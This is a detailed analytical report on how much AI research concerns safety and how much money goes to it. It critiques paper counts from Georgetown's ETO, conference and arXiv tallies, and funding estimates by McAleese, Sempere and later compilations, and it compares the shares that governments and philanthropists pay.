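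The first edition's yearly count of safety papers rose from around 1,800 in 2017 to over 7,000 in 2022, according to DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024), an article on an AI news website. If the total number of AI papers grew at a steady rate, safety's share rose from about 1.4 percent to about 2.6 percent over those years.

The published share does not show this rise because it covers six years of papers combined and is rounded to a whole number. Both editions also cover 2018 to 2022, so the combined share was unlikely to change much between them.

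False positives may have hidden some growth as well. Suppose the true share doubled from 1 to 2 percent, while the classifier found 80 percent of safety papers and wrongly labeled 1 percent of other papers as safety research. The measured share would rise from 1.8 to 2.6 percent, an increase of only 44 percent.

The jump from 30,000 to 45,000 papers probably exaggerates growth between the editions. The second edition dropped 2017 and added 2023, so if the counts for the other years had stayed the same, there would have been about 17,000 safety papers in 2023, more than twice as many as in 2022. ETO did find an especially large increase in 2023, but it also keeps adding papers from earlier years and warns that data for the latest two years may be materially incomplete. Some of the extra papers were therefore probably older ones that the first edition had missed.

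### What the current data imply

ETO's figures, which it publishes on its *Research Almanac* website, now cover 2019 to 2024. Its announcement of the change, *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, gives no new share for safety. The website was last updated on August 11, 2026.

Safety's share of AI research can be calculated from two tables in the Emerging Technology Observatory's Almanac. In the safety table, 11,829 papers have an American author, which is 21 percent of the total and implies about 56,000 safety papers. In the table for all AI research, 459,932 papers have a Chinese author, which is 25 percent of the total and implies about 1.84 million AI papers. Safety's share is therefore about 3 percent, or between 2.9 and 3.2 percent after allowing for rounding in the published percentages.

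| Country | Safety papers | AI papers | Safety share | Growth in safety papers | Growth in AI papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 261,681 | 4.5% | 66% | 35% |
| China | 6,772 | 459,932 | 1.5% | 365% | 119% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 66,723 | 3.9% | 139% | 43% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 77,219 | 3.2% | 119% | 48% |
| India | 2,327 | 186,797 | 1.2% | 1,481% | 212% |

Safety research grew faster than AI research overall in all five countries. The Chinese figures need particular care because they omit papers published only in Chinese. A paper with authors in two countries counts once for each country.

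Comparisons with the earlier editions are less reliable. In 2025 ETO stopped using Web of Science, a commercial database, and lost about 7 percent of its papers, according to *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*. ETO says the loss was fairly even across fields, so it shouldn't have changed safety's share much. The same update replaced ETO's method for identifying authors' institutions and countries, which makes national trends harder to follow. American authors contributed to 40 percent of safety papers in the first edition, 30 percent in the second and 21 percent now, or roughly 12,000, 13,500 and 11,800 papers. The apparent decline in share therefore comes mostly from a larger world total, though the change of method may explain some of it.

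Even the American share of 4.5 percent is well below the Federation's result for the NSF's computing directorate, where robustness, interpretability and fairness received about 10 percent of AI funds between 2018 and 2022. ETO's definition covers all three and more, so a stricter definition doesn't explain the gap. One likely reason is that ETO's AI total includes much applied work from outside computer science. About a tenth of it has a medical application, and State Grid, China's electricity network operator, is one of the companies with the most AI papers. In a 2026 count of conference papers, safety's share was 8 percent.

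The Almanac also misses research that companies don't publish as papers. Its list of the ten companies with the most safety papers includes Robert Bosch, the German engineering firm, with 93, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* for the Almanac calls published research a "single, incomplete indicator" and notes that military and commercial work may never appear in public.

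### How the figure spread

ETO first gave the result to Semafor, a news website, which reported it on April 3, 2024. Semafor explained that ETO used a broad definition and that companies don't publish all their safety research. It also mentioned that CSET had received more than $100 million from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy.

But the article said the low share of papers raised questions about "public and private sector priorities", and its author argued that elected officials who care about AI safety should put more taxpayer money into basic AI research.

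Two days later, DailyAI gave the share as "less than 2%" in one place and 2 percent in another, although ETO's counts point to a slightly higher share. It also wrote that the study "ultimately highlights" a need for universities, governments, companies and funders to invest more effort and money in AI safety. ETO's article contained no funding data and made no such recommendation.

ETO's 2025 update also used loose wording, describing safety as a small fraction of "overall research effort" in the United States and China. Effort could mean researchers' time, computing power or money, none of which ETO measured. The range of 1 to 3 percent that appeared in the journal *Science* also refers to publications.

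Georgetown's 2 percent is a share of papers, so applying it to a research budget does not give a sound estimate of federal spending on safety. Two percent of the $3.91 billion that the US government reports for AI research in fiscal 2024 is $78 million, while using safety's 4.5 percent share of American papers would give $176 million. No major news outlet appears to have claimed outright that safety receives 2 percent of AI funding, but readers could easily make that calculation.

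## A count of conference papers that puts the share at 8 percent

In 2026 a team of researchers counted safety papers at three leading machine learning conferences. They found that 8.3 percent of the papers accepted that year were about AI safety, compared with Georgetown's 2 percent. The team used a narrower definition than Georgetown's, which would be expected to produce a smaller share, but most of the discrepancy disappears when the two counts cover the same years.

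### How the team sorted 55,794 papers

Machine learning researchers publish much of their best work at conferences instead of in journals. The team collected every paper accepted at three of the most competitive ones, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, from 2019 to 2026. NeurIPS 2026 is missing because it had not yet taken place. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese language model, read each title and abstract and put the paper in one of four categories:

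- AI safety, meaning work on advanced models and misalignment
- Truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- Ethics and fairness
- General capabilities

A paper could go in only one category, so research mainly about fairness, factual errors or explaining a credit decision did not count as safety. An estimate using the broad definition would include much of the second and third categories.

| Conference year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | Papers on any subject |
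|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |
| All years | 4.2% | 2,328 | 55,794 |

The missing conference may not change the 2026 share much, since the team found similar shares at all three.

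The definition is narrow, but it still covers a good deal of ordinary machine learning. Interpretability is the largest topic, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training, with 457. Alignment training adjusts a model to behave as people want, and companies now use it on every commercial chatbot, partly to make the product more useful. Without those 457 papers, safety's share over the whole period would fall from 4.2 percent to 3.4 percent.

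Only 101 papers cover some of the topics most closely tied to catastrophic risk: tests for dangerous capabilities, scheming and deception, methods for controlling untrusted models, and biological risk. They make up 4 percent of the safety papers and 0.2 percent of all the papers.

The count leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears, so the team described it as a measure of how far safety has entered mainstream AI research, not of the safety field itself. The team also acknowledged that the boundaries between the four categories are fuzzy. It did not score papers on their relevance to catastrophic risk, because it found that language models judge this poorly and that people sometimes disagree about it.

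### The same years compared

Georgetown's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) found a share of about 2 percent for 2018 to 2023. At the three conferences, the share for 2019 to 2023 was 0.9 percent (215 of 22,661 papers). ETO's current data imply a share of about 3 percent for 2019 to 2024, while the conference share for the same years was 1.9 percent (585 of 31,566 papers).

The narrower definition therefore produces the smaller share when both counts cover the same period. The 8.3 percent figure is for a single year, two years after ETO's data end, and the conference share doubled in between.

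A second count found almost the same rise. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used DeepSeek models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. The share of papers on safety was 0.5 percent in 2020, 1.5 percent in 2023, 4.0 percent in 2024 and 6.4 percent in 2025. The three-conference figures for those years were 0.7, 1.5, 4.2 and 6.1 percent.

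This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because about 59 percent of Silva's papers come from the same three conferences. Both counts also used models from the same developer and nearly identical categories, so they could easily share mistakes.

### Venue, definition and classifier

The conference count and ETO's count cover different papers and use different definitions of safety and different methods of identifying safety papers. No one has varied these three factors one at a time, but the published data give a rough idea of how much each one affects the result.

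ETO's tables show how much the choice of papers affects the safety share when the definition and classifier stay the same. The shares below use ETO's counts of safety papers and all AI papers for 2019 to 2024.

| Authors from | Safety papers | AI papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | About 56,000 | About 1.84 million | About 3% |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | 494 | 25,877 | 1.9% |
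| Tsinghua University | 588 | 14,290 | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | 326 | 4,641 | 7.0% |
| Google | 363 | 4,575 | 7.9% |

The three conferences mostly publish research on AI methods, not the applied work that makes up much of ETO's total, so ETO's classifier would probably find a share well above 3 percent there. If it found the same share as among Google's papers, which is only a guess, the steps from 3 percent to 8.3 percent would look like this:

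| Papers, definition and years | Share |
|---|---|
| All AI papers, ETO's definition and classifier, 2019–2024 | About 3% |
| Three conferences, ETO's definition and classifier, 2019–2024 | Perhaps 8% |
| Three conferences, narrow definition and language model, 2019–2024 | 1.9% |
| Three conferences, narrow definition and language model, 2026 | 8.3% |

On these assumptions, moving to elite conferences multiplies the share by about 2.6, changing the definition and classifier divides it by about four, and moving to 2026 multiplies it by 4.5. Only the last factor doesn't depend on the guess.

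Silva's data allow a more direct test of the definition, because the same models sorted both safety and ethics papers from the same conferences.

| What counts as safety, 2020–2025 | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Silva's safety category | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| Also fairness and discrimination | 3,960 | 5.7% |
| Also privacy and surveillance | 4,936 | 7.1% |
| Also all other ethics research | 6,408 | 9.2% |

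Adding fairness and privacy more than doubles the share. A full count under the broad definition would be even higher, because Silva put robustness and explainability for ordinary AI systems in a separate category that none of these rows includes.

Silva chose the narrow definition to criticize it. Silva argues that AI companies' safety policies, which mostly use a similar definition, leave out racism and other harms that AI already causes. Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race. Silva acknowledges that this is partly because the rules normally classify a paper on racial bias in a language model as ethics. For the same reason, a narrow count can't show that researchers neglect fairness.

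The definition affects trends as well as levels. In Silva's data, ethics stayed between 5 and 7 percent of accepted papers while safety grew from almost nothing. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025) reports that the number of "responsible AI" papers at leading conferences rose 29 percent, from 992 in 2023 to 1,278 in 2024. Safety papers in the three-conference count nearly quadrupled over the same year.

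A wider definition doesn't always produce a larger share, though. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* included robustness and explainability under safety, according to Silva. Yet among 102,329 papers from twelve venues between 2020 and 2025, it found only 2,874 purely safety papers (2.8 percent), or 3.4 percent with the 609 that mixed safety and ethics. The share is low partly because the collection lacked NeurIPS and ICML for 2025, when safety's share was highest, and partly because only papers that matched at least one of 216 keywords went on to a language model.

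The share also depends on the classification method, even under one definition. Silva instructed the first model to keep doubtful cases, and it classified 3,172 papers, or 4.6 percent, as safety papers. A second model then checked whether safety was a main goal of each one and removed nearly a third, which lowered the share to 3.1 percent. When Silva had a model from a different developer repeat this check on a sample, the two models' results matched 85 percent of the time. That is only moderately better than chance, because most papers passed and the results would often have matched anyway.

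False positives, which could badly distort ETO's figure, are probably a smaller problem in the three-conference count. The model marked only nine of 2,701 papers as safety research in 2019, so it wrongly marked at most 0.3 percent of that year's papers. The same error rate in 2026 would account for 0.3 points of the 8.3 percent. But the rate may have risen, because many recent papers on language models mention alignment or harmful outputs in passing, and few papers did in 2019.

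### What AI companies publish

A count of conference papers also leaves out research that companies publish only on their own websites. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026), Finke tried to measure the share of three companies' published research that was about safety. The sample contained 59 OpenAI blog posts from 2016 to 2025, 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers that Google DeepMind had listed since 2023.

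Finke gave the titles to Google's Gemini model, which estimated the probability that each publication was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded the safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a curve for each company.

The share of papers on safety rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at Google DeepMind, where much of the research concerned applications and experimental capabilities. It fell at Anthropic, which has the strongest reputation for safety of the three. Finke suggested that Anthropic's safety research may not have shrunk, and that its product teams may have begun to publish more.

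The samples are small. Anthropic's 86 posts come to about 17 a year, and if half of one year's posts were about safety, the margin of error on that share would be about 24 percentage points either way. Finke noted that the companies' confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did. A post on a company's front page may also represent far more work than one paper in a long list.

A reader of the forum version of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* pointed out that Anthropic puts many safety posts on a separate alignment site, which Finke's program had not searched. This omission makes Anthropic's share too low and may explain some of the decline. Finke agreed that a new version should include those posts.

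Another reader objected that companies often publish safety work but rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable. A company that spent 5 percent of its research budget on safety could therefore publish mostly safety papers. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of scientific research, which lowers safety's share of its papers even if the company spends no less on making its language models safe. The study is a reasonable first look at what these companies publish, but it can't show what share of their research money goes to safety, and it doesn't cover public funding.

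### A count of preprints

A history of AI safety research published in 2026 includes a count of papers on arXiv, the site where AI researchers post most of their work before or instead of formal publication. The count came from a single search that combined a set of safety phrases, so a paper matching several phrases counted only once. The search found 351 papers in 2021, 427 in 2022, 890 in 2023, 2,191 in 2024 and 3,813 in 2025.

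The search covers many papers that the conferences rejected or never received, and it found five times as many safety papers in 2025 as the three-conference count did. The number of papers it found more than doubled between 2023 and 2024. Because the search used neither a language model nor conference acceptances, it is better evidence than Silva's count that the increase was real. Some of the growth may still come from researchers using safety terms for work they would once have described differently.

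Keyword counts depend heavily on the choice of words. In a separate search for interpretability papers, the compiler found that removing "interpretability" as a standalone search term cut the results severalfold, because the word is common in ordinary machine learning papers. Another search, for training on human feedback and related methods, found 1,777 papers from 2025 alone. The compiler thinks these methods have become standard practice and are no longer a safety topic, whereas the three-conference team counted alignment training as safety.

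The arXiv count doesn't give a share of AI research because it has no matching total for 2025. Its 3,813 papers would be 7.6 percent of 50,000 AI papers but 3.8 percent of 100,000 (both totals are invented).

### Who funded the conference papers

None of these shares measures spending. Applying 8.3 percent instead of Georgetown's 2 percent to the US government's AI research budget would quadruple the estimate of federal safety funding without any new spending data.

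The three-conference team collected some evidence about funding. It retrieved the full text of about 2,300 safety papers and searched their first pages and acknowledgments for names on a list of safety organizations, training programs and funders. A language model then checked whether each match was a real affiliation or credit.

About 600 papers had a confirmed link to something on the list. Open Philanthropy was the most common charitable funder, credited in 120 papers. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes smaller grants, was credited in 10, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, in 8.

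The share of safety papers linked to the known safety organizations or their funders fell from five of nine in 2019 to 150 of 954, or 16 percent, in 2026. The 2026 count covers only papers whose text the team could retrieve. Correcting for the roughly 10 percent of affiliations that the team estimates it missed would raise the 2026 figure only to about 17 percent. These organizations and funders now account for a small part of the safety research at these conferences, though more papers are linked to them than before.

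The data don't show that governments paid for the other 804 papers. The list may not have included government funders such as NSF or its counterparts in Europe and China. A paper without a match could come from a team with a government grant, a company's own researchers, or a professor working on a university salary.

A match doesn't rule out public money either, because a paper that credits Open Philanthropy may also credit a government agency. Mila, a research institute in Montreal that receives Canadian public funding, is one of the organizations with the most papers on the team's list. Conversely, a paper that credits only NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program may have had private support, because Open Philanthropy paid for part of that program.

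Even a complete list of funders would show only how many papers each one supported, not how much it spent. An acknowledgment may refer to a grant of several million dollars or to a few months of a student's stipend. But researchers usually cite the award numbers of their government grants, so someone could search the same papers for public agencies and look up the awards. That would identify the governments and grants that fund this research, and the awards could then go into an estimate of spending.

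## Stephen McAleese's estimate of total AI safety funding

People often cite *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a forum post by software engineer Stephen McAleese, for total AI safety funding. McAleese published it in July 2023 on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where many AI safety researchers write, and updated it in January 2025 with data for 2024. The post is mainly a guide for people looking for funding, and its main text doesn't give a total. The totals people cite come from two tables in the comments.

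McAleese's amounts are now out of date. The research nonprofit FAR.AI alone secured more than $30 million in funding commitments in 2025, according to its announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). That is more than a quarter of McAleese's total for the field in 2024.

### The totals it built on

McAleese began with earlier figures of about $9 million for 2017, about $40 million for 2019, and $10 million to $50 million for 2020. The first two count different things, so the more than fourfold difference between them doesn't measure how much funding grew in those two years.

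The 2017 figure comes from Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). Farquhar added up the budgets of organizations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from superhuman AI, and tried to count money when the work took place instead of when a donor announced a grant. Farquhar assumed that each researcher at a company cost $300,000. The totals were $1.75 million for 2014, $3.28 million for 2015 and $6.56 million for 2016.

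Farquhar published these figures in February 2017, so the 2017 figure was a forecast, which Farquhar called "a very loose guess". The forecast was $10.5 million, not $9 million, and included an assumed $1 million for a rationality training group that had not released its finances. Without that group, it would be $9.5 million. Critch's *Time to spend more than 0.00001% of world GDP on human-level AI*, a blog post based on Farquhar's database, does give $9 million a year, but only $5 million of that paid for technical research. The rest went to related efforts such as recruitment.

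The $40 million comes from 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021). 80,000 Hours gives career advice and belongs to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to spend money and time. Its estimate covers only donors who give as part of the movement. Most of the total for all causes came from Open Philanthropy's grants. 80,000 Hours averaged these over 2017 to 2019 because the foundation often pays for three or more years at once, so the "2019" figure for AI includes grants from 2017, the year of Farquhar's forecast. 80,000 Hours also guessed how much smaller donors gave to each cause, and asked readers to treat all the numbers as "extremely rough estimates".

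McAleese took the third figure from the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* and described it as 2020 spending on reducing AI risk. The book came out in March 2020, so Ord can't have counted the whole year's spending.

### Whose money McAleese counted

McAleese used the narrow definition of AI safety, which excludes fairness, privacy, disinformation and effects on jobs. He therefore focused on funders linked to effective altruism and on leading AI companies.

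The best-documented amounts come from grant databases. In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million to AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes mainly from the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, gave about $30 million. The Long-Term Future Fund gave about $4.3 million, which McAleese estimated by assuming that two-thirds of its grants concerned AI. McAleese subtracted Open Philanthropy's donations to the Long-Term Future Fund from the Open Philanthropy total to avoid counting them twice.

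The definition covers a narrow range of risks but counts a broad range of work as research. Open Philanthropy's 2023 grants included $6.9 million, or 15 percent of the $46 million, for Epoch AI, which mostly studies trends in AI development. They also included $245,000 for a program that trains new safety researchers. An estimate limited to research on making AI systems safe would leave out some of this money.

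Timing affects the philanthropic figures too. McAleese counted grants in the year they were awarded, so an $11 million grant to a Berkeley research center counts entirely toward 2021, although it covers five years. McAleese estimated that the FTX Future Fund had given $32 million to AI safety by August 2022. The fund's parent company went bankrupt that November, and McAleese warned that some recipients may never have received their money. The chart of annual funding also omits a $665 million cryptocurrency donation to the Future of Life Institute in 2021, which would have been far larger than anything else on it.

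### Companies: $32 million

Companies rarely publish what they spend on safety research. McAleese estimated what it would cost to run their safety teams as nonprofits by multiplying the number of safety researchers by a typical salary and then by two. The doubling covers payroll taxes, benefits, offices, travel and computing. It is a rule of thumb based on the tax returns of two nonprofits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's total expenses were 1.6 times its wages, and Redwood Research's were 3.3 times.

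| Company | Safety researchers | Median salary | Cost per researcher | Annual contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 5–20 | $200,000 | $400,000 | $1.6–15 million |
| OpenAI | 5–20 | $290,000 | $600,000 | $2.9–20 million |
| Anthropic | 10–40 | $360,000 | $600,000 | $6.2–32 million |
| Conjecture | 5–15 | $150,000 | $300,000 | $1.2–5.5 million |
| All four | | | | $32 million (range $19–54 million) |

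Anthropic's cost per researcher doesn't follow the doubling rule, which would make it $720,000 (twice $360,000). Correcting it would add about $3 million to the total if Anthropic had 25 safety researchers, the middle of the range.

The combined range is narrower than the $11.9 million to $72.5 million obtained by adding the four low ends and adding the four high ends. McAleese used Guesstimate, which repeatedly draws a random value from each range, and four independent draws are seldom all low or all high. But the companies' cost estimates all use the same multiplier, so if it is wrong, it is probably wrong in the same direction for all of them. Using Redwood's ratio instead of two would raise the $32 million to about $53 million, while using the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's would lower it to about $26 million.

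McAleese thought $32 million was probably too low because companies spend much more on computing than nonprofits do. The figure is best read as the cost of an equivalent nonprofit team rather than what the companies spent.

### Academia: $1 million, or perhaps $64 million

The estimate for universities is far less certain. McAleese wanted to count academic safety research that effective altruist funders had not already paid for, such as a government-funded PhD. The low estimate, $220,000 a year, includes only academics connected to effective altruism. The high estimate, $64 million, is about 290 times as large and also includes other academics whose work contributes to the field.

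McAleese chose $1 million as a conservative best guess because Open Philanthropy and similar funders already supported most of the academic safety groups in the post. This is a fair reason to avoid a high figure for those groups, but it barely applies to the many researchers elsewhere who work on robustness or interpretability with ordinary government grants.

McAleese also cites an estimate that academia contributes about as much to AI safety as effective altruism does, even after heavily discounting research that is only loosely related to advanced AI. The three main funds gave about $80 million in 2023, so an equal contribution from academia would exceed even McAleese's high estimate. The disagreement is largely about how much a paper on, say, making image classifiers more transparent helps with the risks of much more capable systems, which can't be determined from grant records.

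### Where governments appear

McAleese's closing list has no separate category for government money. The only public program McAleese identifies there is NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which he included under academia at $10 million a year, raising the academic total for 2023 to $11 million. About $7.5 million of that $10 million was public money, and the rest came from Open Philanthropy.

The list omits the £100 million that the UK government announced in April 2023 for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became the country's AI Safety Institute. McAleese described the taskforce's work as communication about AI risk, international coordination and regulation, but did not estimate its annual spending or how much would go to research. The post also mentions £117 million for doctoral training centers in AI. "Responsible and trustworthy AI" was one of the centers' several priorities,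 and McAleese gave no separate amount for it.

The public share of the total can be calculated from the post's figures for 2023. Philanthropic funds, individual donors, company teams and two company-backed grant programs come to $134.3 million. The table adds $7.5 million for the public part of the NSF program and three values for the rest of academia, all of which is assumed to be public money. The last column also includes $20 million a year for the UK taskforce, roughly what it would spend if the £100 million lasted five or six years.

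| Academia, without the NSF program | Public share, no UK taskforce | Public share, with UK taskforce |
|---|---|---|
| $220,000 (low) | 5% | 17% |
| $1 million (McAleese's choice) | 6% | 18% |
| $64 million (high) | 35% | 41% |

The public share could therefore range from 5 to 41 percent with no change to the philanthropic or company figures. It could be higher if the taskforce spent its money faster. If academia is counted at $1 million and the £100 million is spread over two years, the share would be about 35 percent.

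These percentages are rough, partly because the two company-backed grant programs, worth $10 million each, were announced late in 2023 and probably paid out most of their money later. Removing both would raise the shares by at most four percentage points. The choice of sources matters more, because McAleese searched the databases of philanthropic funds grant by grant but did not do the same for any government agency. A safety project with an Open Philanthropy grant would almost certainly be in the total, while an identical project with an ordinary NSF grant would appear only as part of a guess about academia. This method would tend to produce a low public share whatever governments were spending.

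### Two tables for 2024

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, found the post useful but confusing, and put the amounts into a table in the comments. The table projected $189 million for 2024 and included the warning "Does not consider uncertainty!" The total was originally $169 million, until another reader noticed that the rows added up to $189 million.

McAleese later analyzed grant data for 2024 and posted a revised table with a total of $111.2 million. Here are both tables, in millions of dollars, with some smaller rows combined.

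| Source of money | Sempere's projection | McAleese's revised table |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 80 | 63.6 |
| Jaan Tallinn or the Survival and Flourishing Fund | 20 | 13.2 |
| Future of Life Institute | 30 | 5 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 2 | 4 |
| AI companies' own safety teams | 30 | Not included |
| Company-backed grant programs | Not included | 12.9 |
| UK taskforce | 20 | Not included |
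| NSF | 5 | 10 |
| Other donors and platforms | 2 | 2.5 |
| **Total** | **189** | **111.2** |

Most of the drop from $189 million to $111.2 million comes from differences in what the two estimates include and assume, so it doesn't show that funding fell by 41 percent. The revised table leaves out company teams and the UK taskforce, which made up $50 million of Sempere's total. Another $25 million of the difference comes from the Future of Life Institute. Sempere counted $30 million for the institute, assuming that it could turn its cryptocurrency donation into $300 million and spend it over ten years, but doubted that it would spend close to that much in 2024. McAleese's figure of $5 million was also uncertain, because the institute had not yet published a summary of its grants for that year.

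Neither table includes academia apart from the NSF program. Sempere marked academia as "considered separately", and McAleese's revised table has no row for it. Governments provide $25 million, or 13 percent of the total, in Sempere's table. In McAleese's revised table, they provide only the NSF program's $10 million, or 9 percent. Excluding Open Philanthropy's contribution to that program lowers the government share to 7 percent.

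Adding McAleese's earlier $32 million for company teams and Sempere's $20 million for the taskforce to the revised table gives about $163 million. Using the high estimate for academia would bring the total to about $227 million. Neither total includes the roughly $10 million that the US AI Safety Institute received in fiscal 2024.

### The number that later writers used

Because McAleese's main text gives no grand total, later writers chose different numbers. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) uses Open Philanthropy's $46 million in 2023, the same amount McAleese gives, to illustrate the scale of philanthropic funding. The figure is accurate as an example of one funder's giving, but readers could easily mistake it for the field's total funding.

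In *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, an open letter to policymakers, Lee puts worldwide funding at $0.1 billion to $0.2 billion and cites Sempere's comment as the source. An earlier version, *A better statement on AI risk*, gave the same range in November 2024, before McAleese produced the revised table. A range is a sensible way to report a total that Sempere had labeled as ignoring uncertainty, and this one includes both tables' totals.

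The revised table reached the widest audience through the New York Times' *An Economist Asked, How Much Should We Spend*, a November 2025 article about research by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. The Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted it as *Future-proofing*. The article put global spending on reducing existential risk from AI at "a little over $100 million" in 2024 and credited McAleese. It mentioned that the estimate came from grant databases, but not that the estimate left out companies' own safety teams and nearly all government spending.

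The newspaper then compared this amount with the roughly $300 billion a year, or 1 percent of US GDP, that Jones had concluded could be justified, and calculated that current spending was 0.03 percent of it. This comparison was between worldwide safety funding and a percentage of one country's economy. It was apparently the newspaper's own, since Jones's paper, *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk*, doesn't cite McAleese. Including company teams and the UK taskforce would have raised the 0.03 percent to about 0.05 percent, which would hardly have changed the article's point.

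## Whether governments or philanthropists pay for most AI safety work

Two compilations from 2026 suggest opposite answers. One is the history of AI safety research that counted arXiv papers, posted on a forum in July. It also has a funding table, and its author concluded that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. The other, a digest of charitable funders for grant seekers, lists more than $550 million from philanthropies in 2025 alone, which is more than the history records from governments in all years combined.

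Philanthropists probably provided more money for AI safety work than governments did in 2025. Under the narrow definition, governments supplied roughly 20 to 30 percent of the two groups' combined funding. Under the broad definition, the government share could range from under a third to slightly more than half, depending mainly on how much EU research counts as trustworthy AI. These shares exclude companies' spending on their own safety teams.

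### How the history reached its conclusion

The history records $763.6 million in itemized grants between 2005 and mid-2026. Philanthropies gave $415 million of this, a fund backed by AI companies gave $9 million, and governments gave $339 million, or 44 percent.

| Government program | Amount in the history | What the amount is |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | $159 million | £100 million announced in 2023, plus a research fund |
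| Safeguarded AI (UK) | $74 million | A £59 million program budget |
| Canada's AI safety institute | $36.5 million | C$50 million over five years |
| NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million | Two years of planned grants, partly philanthropic |
| Australia's AI safety institute | $19.7 million | A$29.9 million over four years |
| US AI Safety Institute | $10 million | One year's budget |
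| DARPA's program on deceiving AI systems | $10 million | One year's budget request |
| EU AI Office | $9.8 million | €9.08 million, with no period given |
| **Total** | **$339 million** | |

Philanthropies still gave more than governments over the whole period, so the claim that governments overtook them can only be about recent years. The data support that claim. The history itemizes about $577 million in grants from 2022 onward, and all the government money falls in those years, which makes the government share 59 percent. In another passage the author makes a much weaker comparison, between the combined total of eight government programs and the $177 million from a single donor, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025).

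Most of the government entries are not itemized grants. The author acknowledges that some are stated program budgets rather than money paid out. Canada's entry, for example, counts five years of an institute's funding in a single year.

The UK entry also contains private money. At the history's exchange rate of $1.25 to the pound, the £100 million announced in 2023 accounts for $125 million of the entry. The other $34 million matches the £27 million in the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. The project opened with just over £15 million from a coalition of funders, according to Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme* (2025). Manifund's digest of funders, *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the charitable funder Schmidt Sciences among the backers. They haven't published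 how much each gave, so nobody outside the project can subtract the private part.

These problems make the government total too high, but the history also omits a large public commitment. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem* (2025) reports that in June 2025 the UK government promised its institute £240 million. At the history's exchange rate, that is $300 million, nearly as much as all the history's government entries combined.

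The philanthropic side has a larger gap. The history gives two totals for Open Philanthropy, $176.8 million from adding up individual grants and $304.5 million from the foundation's annual totals. The $763.6 million includes only the smaller one. The annual totals stop at 2024 because the author had no figure for 2025. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, has since reported committing $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, which covers training, events and other help for people entering the field (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, September 2026). That is more than everything the history records for the foundation up to 2024, although the foundation's categories may be wider.

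The table adds these corrections one at a time, keeping the history's method of counting commitments in full.

| Change to the history's data | Government share |
|---|---|
| None | 44% |
| Use Open Philanthropy's annual totals | 38% |
| Also add Coefficient Giving's $351 million for 2025 | 27% |
| Also add the UK's £240 million | 41% |

Adding only the UK money to the published total gives 60 percent. The result therefore depends heavily on which large announcements the compiler found, and one missing entry can reverse it.

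### What the philanthropic total contains

The digest doesn't cover governments, so it can't show by itself whether they or philanthropists pay for more AI safety work. An August version put Coefficient Giving at about $400 million for 2025 and all the listed philanthropies together at roughly $550 million. The November version gives $409 million and about $566 million, respectively.

The $409 million is the sum of $324.3 million in grants from the foundation's AI fund and $85.0 million from a second fund. The second fund's name refers to global catastrophic risks in general, so some of its money may have gone to other causes. The foundation's own figure of $351 million is better, partly because Manifund found that the public grants database omits several of the foundation's largest recent grants. Using that figure lowers the total for all the philanthropies to about $508 million.

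Even for one foundation in one year, the estimate depends on which categories it includes. For Coefficient Giving in 2024, the history gives about $28 million for technical safety and notes that the foundation itself had given a figure of about $50 million. McAleese's revised table gives $63.6 million. Coefficient Giving now puts its 2024 commitments at $168 million, six times the lowest of these figures.

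The digest warns that some money may appear in two rows, as when one fund gives through another. The known cases are small, such as the $1.75 million in grants that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made through Manifund in 2025.

The total includes much besides research, which is a bigger problem for an estimate of research spending. Fieldbuilding can mean career advice, shared offices or media projects. The digest lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund at $35 million, but according to one breakdown of its 2025 grants, about $29 million went to AI organizations and most of the rest to biosecurity and other causes. Some of those AI organizations work on policy or public campaigns.

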